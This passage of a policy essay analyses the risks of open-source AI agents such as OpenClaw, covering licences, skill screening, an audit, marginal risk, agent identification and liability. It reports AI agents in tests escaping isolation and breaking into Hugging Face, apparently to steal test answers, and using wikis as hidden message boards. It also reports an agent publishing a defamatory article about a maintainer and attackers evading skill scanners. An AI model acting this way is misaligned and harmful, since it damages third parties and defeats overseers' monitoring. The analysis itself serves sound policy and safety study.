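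OpenAI's Codex, an open-source coding agent, has a different default. It runs commands on the user's computer inside a sandbox that normally lets them change files only in the project folder and blocks internet access. Codex asks the user for permission when a command needs more access. This is a small inconvenience for programmers, since much of their work takes place in one folder. A personal assistant that reads email and books restaurants would have to ask so often that its users might well turn the sandbox off, so a safe default for a coding agent may be a poor model for OpenClaw.

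Lin (2026) writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that IT departments in most organisations ban these agents by default. Lin was announcing a product meant to change their minds, which had not reached version 1.0 by late September. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026) describes it as a control system that keeps firm boundaries between groups of users and lets a company replace the model, harness or sandbox. OpenAI, which runs persistent agents for its own work, combines a sandbox with automatic review, a separate identity for each agent and monitoring, a setup that few people running an assistant at home could fully reproduce.

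### Warnings and licence terms

A warning works only if somebody reads it. OpenClaw's trust model warns operators that their assistant can run any command and that people may try to trick it, but someone who buys a hosted product built on OpenClaw may never see that page. The MIT licence requires forks to keep only one warning, the disclaimer of liability, which protects the developers rather than the user.

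A publisher could choose a licence that forbids harmful uses. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under one of them in 2022. For example, the licence forbids using the model to harass people or to spread false information to harm them. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version has to impose the same restrictions, so in principle they also apply to forks.

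A licence that forbids certain uses doesn't meet the Open Source Definition, the criteria that the Open Source Initiative uses to decide which licences count as open source. Under the definition, a licence may not discriminate against any person or group, or restrict use in any field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. An agent released under a licence with forbidden uses can still have public code, but it isn't open source by this definition.

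Defenders of the definition say this strictness is practical because a large program combines code from hundreds of projects, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, a company would have to check them all. Vague terms cause trouble even when nobody intends harm. The licence of a popular data-handling program requires people to use it "for Good, not Evil", and Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, treats that licence as non-free.

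Enforcement is also uncertain. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright. But another appeals court held in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that breaking a rule about how to use software infringes copyright only if the rule is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy. A publisher whose agent is used in a fraud might therefore have only a claim for breach of contract, and could struggle to prove its losses.

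The publisher has to identify an infringer before it can sue. It can ask a site such as GitHub to take down an infringing fork without knowing who posted it, but that doesn't remove copies on private computers. A fraudster willing to risk prison is unlikely to worry about a licence. The terms are more likely to influence an established company that is easy to identify and has lawyers who read licences. They therefore mostly burden people who would have obeyed the law anyway.

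### Screening skills on ClawHub

After release, a project can still check the add-ons that other people publish. OpenClaw says ClawHub combines several automatic scanners with checks on where a skill came from and review by human moderators. One scanner is VirusTotal, which compares files with known malware, and OpenClaw later added scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent. ClawHub attaches each verdict to a particular version of a skill and can block downloads of a version it finds malicious.

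The scanners often flag harmless skills. In one month in spring 2026, the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation cases, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills had wrongly triggered the automatic warning. These false warnings delay honest authors, damage their reputations and take up the team's time.

Malicious skills also get through. The security company Trail of Bits bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners used by skills.sh, another registry. In June, months after screening began, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported more malicious skills, including two that stole data from Macs. Screening can still stop crude campaigns such as ClawHavoc, even if a careful attacker can avoid it.

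ClawHub's screening still applies to forks that download skills from it, because ClawHub's servers block withdrawn versions. But a fork's maintainer can choose another registry. Users can also install a plugin from GitHub or from a file someone sent them, which OpenClaw doesn't intend to prevent, since people own their machines.

Version 2.0 requires ClawHub to specify an exact version of the code when it installs a skill from GitHub, so the author can't replace the contents unnoticed. This wouldn't have stopped money-radar, which downloaded new instructions each time it ran.

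### Too many vulnerability reports

Anyone can read OpenClaw's code and report a flaw, and many of the reports are wrong. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, the project received 1,309 reports on GitHub, about 12 a day. Steinberger writes that the maintainers published 535 of them as security advisories and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical.

Some of the rejected reports were clearly invalid, such as the complaint that an agent designed to run commands can run them. But the share of invalid reports also depends on what the project counts as a vulnerability. Under its trust model, the maintainers act on a prompt injection attack only if it also gets past a rule, a login or a sandbox. An operator whose agent was tricked into emailing a bank statement to a stranger might consider that a vulnerability too. The policy is still useful, because no change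 to the code would make a model ignore every hostile email, and maintainers need time for the flaws they can fix.

False reports take up maintainers' time. In January, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after a flood of plausible but worthless submissions. Some projects have gone further and banned contributions from AI agents.

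Steinberger acknowledges that making OpenClaw more secure took features away from people running it on a single computer, mostly to prevent attacks that arise when several people share an installation. He thinks it was worth it because companies now use shared installations.

The project has also written 148 rules that check proposed code for known mistakes, to keep old flaws from returning. The rules are part of the public code, so a fork maintainer could easily run them too. They might find flaws the fork inherited, as long as its code still resembles the original.

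### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026 OpenClaw published the results of an audit by Trail of Bits. The audit was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme in which security engineers use AI models to look for flaws in open-source software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that the engineers review findings before they reach a project's maintainers, then help write patches and tests. The review should spare maintainers false reports. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the programme found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects in its first week.

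Engineers audited OpenClaw's security using workflows built around Codex and checked the results themselves. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's own account, lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical.

Several design faults kept recurring:

- Permissions didn't always carry over when one request led to several steps. A guest with limited access might, for example, start a task whose later steps run with the owner's permissions.
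- The code sometimes had more than one internal name for the same thing, so a rule that blocked one name could miss another.
- OpenClaw sometimes checked one file or action and then used a different one.
- A task that was already running could keep its access after the operator had withdrawn it.

These faults are especially likely in agents, which pass work between tools and may run for days. Fixing individual cases doesn't always remove the underlying problem. According to the notes for version 2.0, OpenClaw still checks whether a file is inside the approved folder shortly before using it, so the path can change in the brief time between.

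The project fixed every flaw it could act on in version 2.0, about three weeks before it published the results, and in a maintenance release for users of older code. That is a good record, but the engineers confirmed only 24 flaws, and many more may remain. OpenAI also employs Steinberger and gives money to the foundation, so it was paying to examine a project it has an interest in. OpenClaw's users paid nothing for the audit, though the repairs may have inconvenienced them, and forks can copy those repairs if their maintainers have the time.

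### Versions that stay supported

Frequent updates fix problems but can also break things. In the summer of 2026, OpenClaw introduced "extended-stable" releases for users who prefer fewer changes. According to OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS*, a new one comes out every month, and the project adds later security and reliability fixes to it. The first was based on version 2026.6.11.

Users of extended-stable releases go without new features for a while, and without some parts of the system. According to OpenClaw's *Release policy*, these releases include the gateway and official plugins but leave out the phone and desktop apps. Support lasts only until the next extended-stable release, with a minimum of one month. A fork that took 37 days to adopt a patch, as Neovim typically did, could miss the whole support period. Even so, an extended-stable release gives a fork maintainer a steadier base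 than the main code, which changes every day.

### What a foundation can do about forks

The OpenClaw Foundation can provide the original project with staff, money and some independence from any one company. OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation names ten full-time employees, six of them engineers. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. Organisations that support open-source software can also have duties as stewards under EU cybersecurity law.

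The foundation signs official releases cryptographically, as OpenClaw's documentation describes, so users can check that a download came from the foundation. Signatures make it harder for a criminal to pass off an altered copy as the official program, but they don't show that the code is safe, and an unsigned fork isn't necessarily dangerous. If the foundation owns the trademark, it can also object when a fork uses the OpenClaw name misleadingly. Anthropic's complaints about the name Clawdbot show that such objections can work.

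The project can also help forks that want help. Tencent, for example, has a direct channel for sharing news of vulnerabilities with the project. This lets a large company prepare a fix before attackers know about the flaw, but it isn't practical for tens of thousands of forks.

The foundation can't force anyone to install an update, restore a safeguard or stop running an old version. A stricter licence wouldn't help much either, because developers could continue from the last MIT-licensed version. When HashiCorp put a more restrictive licence on its program Terraform in 2023, other companies forked the older code to create OpenTofu.

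In the invented case, a foundation set up by the volunteers could publish a warning about the company's product. If the foundation owned the agent's name, it might also be able to stop the company from using that name, but the company could still sell the same assistant under a different name without the approval step.

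## Whether open agents are riskier than closed ones

A publisher can't control its forks, but this makes open release more dangerous only if the forks let people do harm they couldn't have done otherwise. Researchers call this added danger marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step test for it:

1. Specify the threat, meaning who might do what, and how.
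2. Work out how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open release adds to the risk.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) proposed a test for marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. The paper found that research at the time was too thin to establish this risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The test was designed for models, so assessing an agent means applying it twice, once to the harness and once to the model.

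The answers also depend on what open models are compared with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, summarises earlier advice to compare them with closed models or with older technology. Comparing each new open-weight model only with the previous one can mislead, because ten releases that each add a little risk may together add a lot.

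### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The best-documented case involving closed agents was an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. It ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have, in an environment that should have been isolated. Agents using two models got past the controls and reached the internet. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and the other was a research model that it never meant to release. Without any person directing them to, the agents then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

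OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July and attributes most of it to the research model. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected to the test, according to Hugging Face's timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes.

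The figure of about 17,600 automated actions also comes from the timeline. It counts the actions from 9 to 13 July that investigators could recover, an average of nearly three a minute. The true total may be higher, since Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions "tens of thousands". The figure covers the whole campaign, including work on an outside computer that the agents used as a base, so not all of the recovered actions took place inside Hugging Face.

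Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with monitoring software that uses language models to sort alerts, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, while investigating an alert on its own network, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that the two incidents were the same.

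OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but no such monitoring covered these tests. Another company noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, although OpenAI controlled the harness, the model and the computers they ran on.

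On 28 July OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. In September Satter, a Reuters journalist, reported that OpenAI had admitted its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, which its officials had known for weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes more sites found by outside researchers, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. The researchers believe that a separate group of agents with permission to use the web was responsible. OpenAI told Reuters that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion.

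Other companies soon made similar disclosures. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests and found that its models had accessed the systems of three real organisations, two of which hadn't noticed. A misunderstanding with Irregular, a testing company, had left internet access on (Xinhua, 2026). Muncaster (2026) reported a fourth case in September, and Moon (2026) reported further incidents in October. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also attacked a real target after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access, according to Fortune (2026).

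All these incidents happened in tests, mostly tests of hacking ability, so they don't show how often the closed agents people buy do such things.

### What an identifiable company could do afterwards

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down the family of research models and restricted access to their weights. It also had records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, so it could reconstruct much of what had happened. In August it published its findings, and two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, published their own.

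Outsiders also knew which companies to question. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI a list of questions with a deadline, and the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta two days after its disclosure. A public-interest law group sued OpenAI in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

If a stranger had run the same attack with an open-weight model on private hardware, Hugging Face could still have detected it and fixed the flaws. But nobody could have withdrawn the model, and the stranger would have had no reason to come forward or keep records.

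This advantage of closed agents depends partly on the company's honesty. OpenAI set the terms of the outside review, which covered roughly the week of the break-in, according to a September report in Fortune (2026). The public learned about the wikis from outside researchers and journalists.

### The test applied to one threat

Suppose a criminal with little hacking skill wants an agent to break into a company's network and copy its customer records.

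Much of this risk exists without open agents. Skilled attackers could already break into networks, and the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude Code with a hosted model. The existing risk from unskilled criminals is lower, because they can't use OpenAI's research model, and the provider of a hosted product may refuse their requests or close their accounts.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that a company's usual defences still apply when an agent attacks it. These include giving each account only the access it needs and using credentials that expire quickly. OpenAI's technical report agrees, but warns against trusting any single control, because agents can search for gaps very quickly. These defences work equally well whether the attacking agent is open or closed.

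An open harness seems to add little to this threat. A working harness can be about 100 lines long, so withholding OpenClaw would delay the criminal only briefly.

Open weights could add much more risk, because they let an attacker avoid both refusals and a provider's monitoring. Open-weight models are also capable enough for this to matter. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, performs roughly as well in AISI's tests as Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's July disclosure. But there is no well-documented intrusion that depended on open weights. Hugging Face at first thought its attacker might be using either an open-weight model or a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed, but the attacker was using neither.

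Defenders need no special measures against a harness because it adds so little. Closed models are a few months ahead of open-weight ones, and defenders can use that time to prepare, but only if they install patches before open-weight models catch up. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities seen in July.

The main uncertainty is how much misuse goes unseen. Anthropic could search its own transcripts, but nobody can search the logs of every privately run agent. The number of known incidents therefore can't show whether open or closed agents are safer.

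The harness matters more when the threat is an accident. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym. With ChatGPT's normal harness and standing instructions, the rate could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI changed both together, so the result doesn't show how much the harness contributed. But it suggests that a fork that removes these protections could be far more dangerous with the same model.

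The table extends the comparison to other threats.

| Threat | What an open harness adds | What open weights add |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by a hostile operator | Little | Possibly a lot, and more as models improve |
| Simple fraud and harassment | Some convenience | Little from a new release, since older open-weight models already write convincing messages |
| Prompt injection | Little, since closed agents read hostile text too | Depends on how well the particular model resists |
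| Unpatched flaws in agent code | A lot in neglected forks | Nothing directly |
| Mistakes without an attacker | A lot if a fork removes approval steps or a sandbox | Unclear, for lack of direct comparisons |

### Do the benefits hold up?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models aid innovation, competition and transparency, and spread decision-making power. Defenders of open agents make more specific claims.

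The Hugging Face case supports two of them, local data and independence from one vendor. Investigators there first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They switched to running GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which helped them do in hours what would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

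This is one case, reported by a company whose business is hosting open models, and the benefit came from open weights rather than an open harness. An OpenClaw user who connects the agent to Claude still sends their prompts to Anthropic. Storing files locally also has risks, as the theft of an OpenClaw folder in February showed. A closed provider can reduce the problem too. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models, though only after the attack.

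Inspection clearly benefits the harness, as outsiders' work on OpenClaw's code has shown, but it reveals little about the model. Closed companies can also hire auditors, though their customers usually can't check the results.

Secrecy may also protect closed code less than it used to. OpenAI says the July intrusion shows that models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. But according to Hugging Face's timeline, the first flaw the agents exploited there gave them the source code of the program they were attacking, which makes the intrusion a weaker example.

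Researchers benefit from open agents because they can change one part at a time, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared two harnesses with the same model. Outsiders can also test closed agents, but usually only in ways the company permits.

The evidence on repair is mixed. Outsiders can propose fixes quickly, as Ethiack did for OpenClaw, but Lefeuvre and colleagues found that popular forks of other software often lacked such fixes.

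### Should developers restrict open release?

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the model back. A developer that holds a model back can still release it later.

The July incident strengthens this argument because it shows what such models can do outside the laboratory. If open-weight models match them within months, criminals could use the same abilities against targets of their choice.

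After the intrusion at Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for every defender to have broad access to AI. His company profits from open models, but its experience supports him. The attack came from a closed company's models, and other closed models refused to help investigate it, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. A ban on open release would have left the company with fewer options that weekend and would not have prevented the attack.

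Restricting open-weight models in one country may also do little if developers elsewhere keep publishing them. GLM and Kimi, the open-weight models that matter most here, are Chinese.

Delangue argues persuasively for giving defenders access, but they could get it before everyone else. A developer could give a new model to security teams, including copies to run on their own computers, and publish the weights some months later. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and small organisations might be left out. Still, a delay seems worth these drawbacks for models with strong hacking abilities, because public weights can't be withdrawn. The case for withholding a harness is much weaker, since an attacker can easily write another and the public would lose the chance to inspect the original.

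## Tracing an agent to a responsible person

In the invented case, the agent posted the false accusation on the customer's own social media account, so the person it harmed knows whose agent was responsible. If the agent had used its own account under a made-up name, that person might have had nobody to sue. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that "Which AI Did It?" must be answered before any question of accountability. They think this is unusually hard because software has no body and can copy itself, split, merge or vanish.

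Finding the operator may not be enough either. To learn whether the skill, the fork or the model caused the post, an investigator needs a record of what the model received and returned. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a February survey of 300 business leaders in which only 26% were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident. Arkose Labs, which ran the survey, sells protection against bots.

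### The traces an agent leaves

An agent needs accounts, a computer and usually some money, and each can leave a record. The third column of the table is based on American law. Under that law, someone who doesn't know who harmed them can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena, a legal demand for records.

| Trace | Who holds it | How an injured person could get it | If an open-weight model runs on private hardware |
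|---|---|---|---|
| Model account, with billing details and often the requests | Model provider | Subpoena | Missing |
| Hosting account for a rented server | Cloud company | Subpoena | Missing, though a home internet provider may know the customer |
| Payment method | Bank or card company, and whoever it paid | Subpoena | Missing for the model and server |
| Platform login, with email and internet addresses | The website where the agent acted | Subpoena | Still there |
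| Local logs | The operator | Court order, after finding the operator | Still there, unless the operator or a fork removed them |

The search usually starts at the website where the harm appeared. Its login records may include an internet address, which can be traced to a cloud company or home internet provider that may know the customer's name. Each step can require a separate subpoena, and companies delete old records, so a slow case may fail. An operator can also hide the address with a VPN, a service that passes internet traffic through another computer.

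American courts often protect a speaker's anonymity until the person suing shows some evidence for the claim. Federal law generally stops email companies from giving the contents of emails to private litigants, although police can get them with a warrant.

An operator who runs an open-weight model at home can still be traced through the website's login records, but there is no independent record of what the model was doing.

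### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

The OpenClaw agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 was called MJ Rathbun. It had offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a free charting program with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. Matplotlib requires a person who understands the code to take part in every contribution, and the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners to learn from.

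Within about 40 minutes, on 11 February, the agent published an article called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", according to the Longterm Wiki. The article accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

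Shambaugh asked the owner to contact him, anonymously if they preferred, and wrote that finding the computer was impossible in practice. He later suggested that the owner could prove their claim without giving a name by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

GitHub's public records showed that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. This pattern suggests that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show what instructions the software had.

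The operator came forward about six days after the attack but remained anonymous. They called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh reports that the agent ran in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, and that the operator switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. They usually gave the agent a few words of guidance, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

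The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator didn't explain why the agent had kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it stopped being active on GitHub. He had found clues to the operator's location but didn't publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

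Shambaugh, the victim, estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These estimates rest partly on statements from the operator, who had a reason to play down their role. The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, so its author could post there, but outsiders couldn't check the rest of the account.

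The sandbox and separate accounts were sensible precautions that protected the operator's private data, but they also removed the obvious links between the agent and its owner. A court might still have learned more about the owner than Shambaugh could alone, because GitHub and the model providers probably held some records. Nobody seems to have sued, since his posts don't mention a lawsuit.

Readers knew whom to blame for a second mistake in the same episode because the publisher and reporter were named. The news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and its reporter apologised.

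### What an agent identifier contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance, or running copy, of an AI system its own identifier. Two copies of the same agent can behave differently because of their instructions, a malfunction or an attacker. Separate identifiers would help an investigator work out which copy a complaint is about and whether someone had hijacked it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) adds that linking an agent's actions to a person or company can help others trust the agent.

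Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design from a workshop of 25 specialists held that August. An operator registers the agent with an independent registry, which records the person or company responsible for it and issues an identifier. The identifier works like a car's number plate. A website can check that it is valid without learning who is responsible for the agent, but if the agent causes harm, the injured person can ask the registry, through a legal process, to identify the responsible person or company.

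The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, listing the models it uses, the tests it has been through, the company that supplies it, the person it acts for, what it may do and who approved that. Each service would decide how much to check. A forum might ignore the identifier, while a bank could ask for the owner's name and proof that the owner had authorised a transfer.

Proof of that kind is called authenticated delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending the standards behind "log in with Google" buttons. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has allowed the agent to do. For the iPad errand, you could authorise the agent to search your mail and send one message, but not to delete anything. The mail service would check the tokens' signatures and refuse any request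 outside those limits. If you give the agent your password instead, the service can't tell whether you or the agent is acting.

Technical standards for identifying agents are unfinished. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes several groups discussing the problem at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US Senate bill, S. 5051, would have the federal standards agency NIST choose or develop open methods for verifying agents and for granting and withdrawing their authority.

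### Why the receiving service has to check

A label in an agent's code proves little, because a fork can drop it or copy the label of a more trusted agent. Tech Policy Press compares such labels to someone in a costume shouting that they are a police officer, when people need a badge they can check. In Web Bot Auth, one system for providing such a badge, whoever runs a bot signs its requests with a secret key. A fork can't forge the signature without the key. But the signature identifies the company or person running the bot, who may not be the person the bot acts for.

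A fork can also omit the signature, so the system works only if websites refuse or restrict unsigned requests. Like a bank's other controls, these measures work whether or not the agent is a fork.

Few websites could practically refuse every unidentified agent today. Stojan reports that 97.7% of the agent sessions Arkose Labs classified as legitimate carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. If that is even roughly right, a website with this policy would turn away nearly all legitimate agents.

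An agent can also pass as a person. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenClaw can control a browser where its owner is already logged in. To catch such agents, a website might have to make human visitors prove they are human.

Even a valid identifier can lead to the wrong person. If an attacker hijacks an agent through prompt injection, its identifier still points to the owner, who may be a victim too. A fraudster could also register an agent in the name of a shell company.

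It is also unclear whether an identifier would have helped Shambaugh. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter checks for riskier actions, such as opening a bank account or ordering biological materials. Publishing a blog post would probably count as low-risk, so the agent might never have had to show an identifier. GitHub could have required one anyway, since the agent used the site to publish its attack.

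### Privacy, anonymity and gatekeeping

A registry that links agents to their owners could expose a great deal about what people do online. Hadfield and colleagues accept this risk and suggest collecting little data, leaving sensitive details with a neutral third party and releasing them only through a legal process. These safeguards would stop websites from routinely learning who their visitors are. They wouldn't prevent a leak like Moltbook's, so the registry would need much better security than Moltbook had.

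Some people also have good reasons to stay anonymous. A whistleblower might use an agent to publish documents, and a pseudonym would hide her name from readers but not from a government that could force the registry to reveal it. She could publish by hand instead, or the rules could exempt ordinary speech, though that exemption would also cover attacks like the one on Shambaugh. It seems better to require identifiers for payments and other high-risk actions first, and to leave disputes about speech to the courts, which already have ways of deciding when to unmask an anonymous writer.

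Websites might also use identifiers to shut out agents they dislike. A shop could block any agent that compares its prices with a competitor's. Pattison and colleagues say that platforms already block users' agents, often secretly. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over access by such agents and won a preliminary injunction. Pattison and colleagues think the case points towards a rule that an agent needs the website's permission as well as the user's.

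They don't object to agents identifying themselves. In return, they want platforms to disclose how they treat agents and restrict them only as needed to prevent specific harms. This is a fair exchange, but a platform that profits from blocking agents has little reason to accept it voluntarily.

Registries could also become gatekeepers. If registration required an expensive code review, a large company could pay for it, but a hobbyist with a fork probably couldn't. A registry that only records who is responsible for an agent could be much cheaper, because it wouldn't have to review the code.

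### What open-source projects require

Open-source projects also have to decide which agents to deal with, and some have written rules without waiting for identifiers. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched the 2,000 most-starred active projects on GitHub for AI rules in dedicated policy files, contributor guides and instruction files for coding agents, then checked the matches by hand. They found 245 policies and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel.

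The three researchers divided the 281 policies among themselves and classified what each one required. As a check, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 90% of the labels.

| Rule | Policies, out of 281 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI-generated code | 234 | 83.3% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 189 | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 137 | 48.8% |
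| Holds the human contributor accountable | 122 | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI-generated code | 42 | 14.9% |
| Explicitly bars autonomous agents | 26 | 9.3% |

The paper's other figure for bans on autonomous agents, 13.8%, is their share of the 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions that the researchers recorded. The 9.3% in the table probably understates how many projects would reject an unsupervised agent, because a project that bans all AI contributions doesn't need a separate rule about agents, and many others require a person to review and understand the code. However, the researchers found a policy for only about 12% of the 2,000 popular projects.

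Some policies ban OpenClaw by name. The one for llama.cpp, a program for running language models, includes instructions for agents themselves to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. This works only if the agent reads and follows the instructions, and a badly configured agent may ignore them.

A different weakness of the accountability rules is that the responsible person can stay anonymous. Mastodon, a social network, makes the human contributor solely responsible for a contribution, but a GitHub account doesn't have to show that person's real name. The project can reject the code and ban the account, but the operator can then open another, as MJ Rathbun itself suggested after Shambaugh turned down its code, according to the Longterm Wiki.

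## Who is liable under existing American law

An injured person who has identified the people behind an agent must still show that one of them is legally liable. No American court appears to have decided whether the publisher of an open-source agent is liable when somebody's copy causes harm. The closest ruling, *Risley v. Uniswap Labs* (2023), concerned a different kind of open code. People who had lost money on fraudulent cryptocurrency tokens sued the company behind the trading software that the fraudsters had used. A federal judge dismissed the case, comparing it to suing the developer of a self-driving car because someone used the car to rob a bank. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal claims in 2025. Those claims rested on securities law, so the case is only weak evidence of how a court would treat a claim that an agent's publisher was careless.

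Most of the law that matters here is state law, which varies. Suppose that everyone in the invented case lives in California.

### Negligence, party by party

California law holds people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. To win, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm. In the invented case, there are arguments for and against holding each party liable.

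| Party | Possible carelessness | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who published the agent | Releasing a powerful agent that others could easily make unsafe | Their version asked before acting, and the company removed that step |
| Company that sold the fork | Removing the approval step | The customer added a stranger's skill |
| Skill author | Writing a hostile or badly worded instruction | The instruction was harmless in agents that ask first |
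| Model provider | Supplying a model that sometimes produces bad requests | The harness should check requests before running them |
| Customer, if the accused person sues her | Letting an untested assistant post in her name | She asked it only to clear up files and pay bills |

The company is in the weakest position. It knew about the approval step, removed it for convenience and sold the modified agent to people who had no way of knowing it was gone. It could argue that the customer would have approved the payment without reading the prompt, as many people do, but that argument is less plausible for a prompt to delete her family photographs.

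The volunteers' best argument is that somebody else's decision came between their work and the harm. Lawyers call this an intervening cause, and it doesn't always end the earlier party's liability. If someone's conduct is careless because it gives criminals an opportunity, a crime that takes advantage of it doesn't excuse them. The company therefore couldn't avoid liability by blaming a malicious skill, since hostile instructions are one of the things an approval step guards against.

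Courts have been less likely to hold manufacturers liable when customers remove a safety device. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for a worker's injury. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder without its guard, the same court added that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard. California courts don't have to follow either decision, but the decisions suggest that the volunteers should explain prominently why the approval step exists, and that they would then have a good defence.

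A court could also end the case earlier by finding that the volunteers owed no duty. LawAI, a research institute, has published a proposal that courts decide duty using clear categories that favour injured people, and consider the details of each case under breach and causation. Under that approach, a court might hold that everyone who publishes an agent owes a duty of care, then find that these volunteers were careful enough.

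Duty is a bigger obstacle to recovering the money. Negligence law usually doesn't cover purely financial losses. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that had lost customers because of a gas leak near Los Angeles. The 8,000 euros are such a loss, so the customer would probably have to rely on her contract with the company, and she has no contract with the volunteers. The photographs are closer to damaged property, although courts disagree about whether data counts as property and rarely award much for sentimental value.

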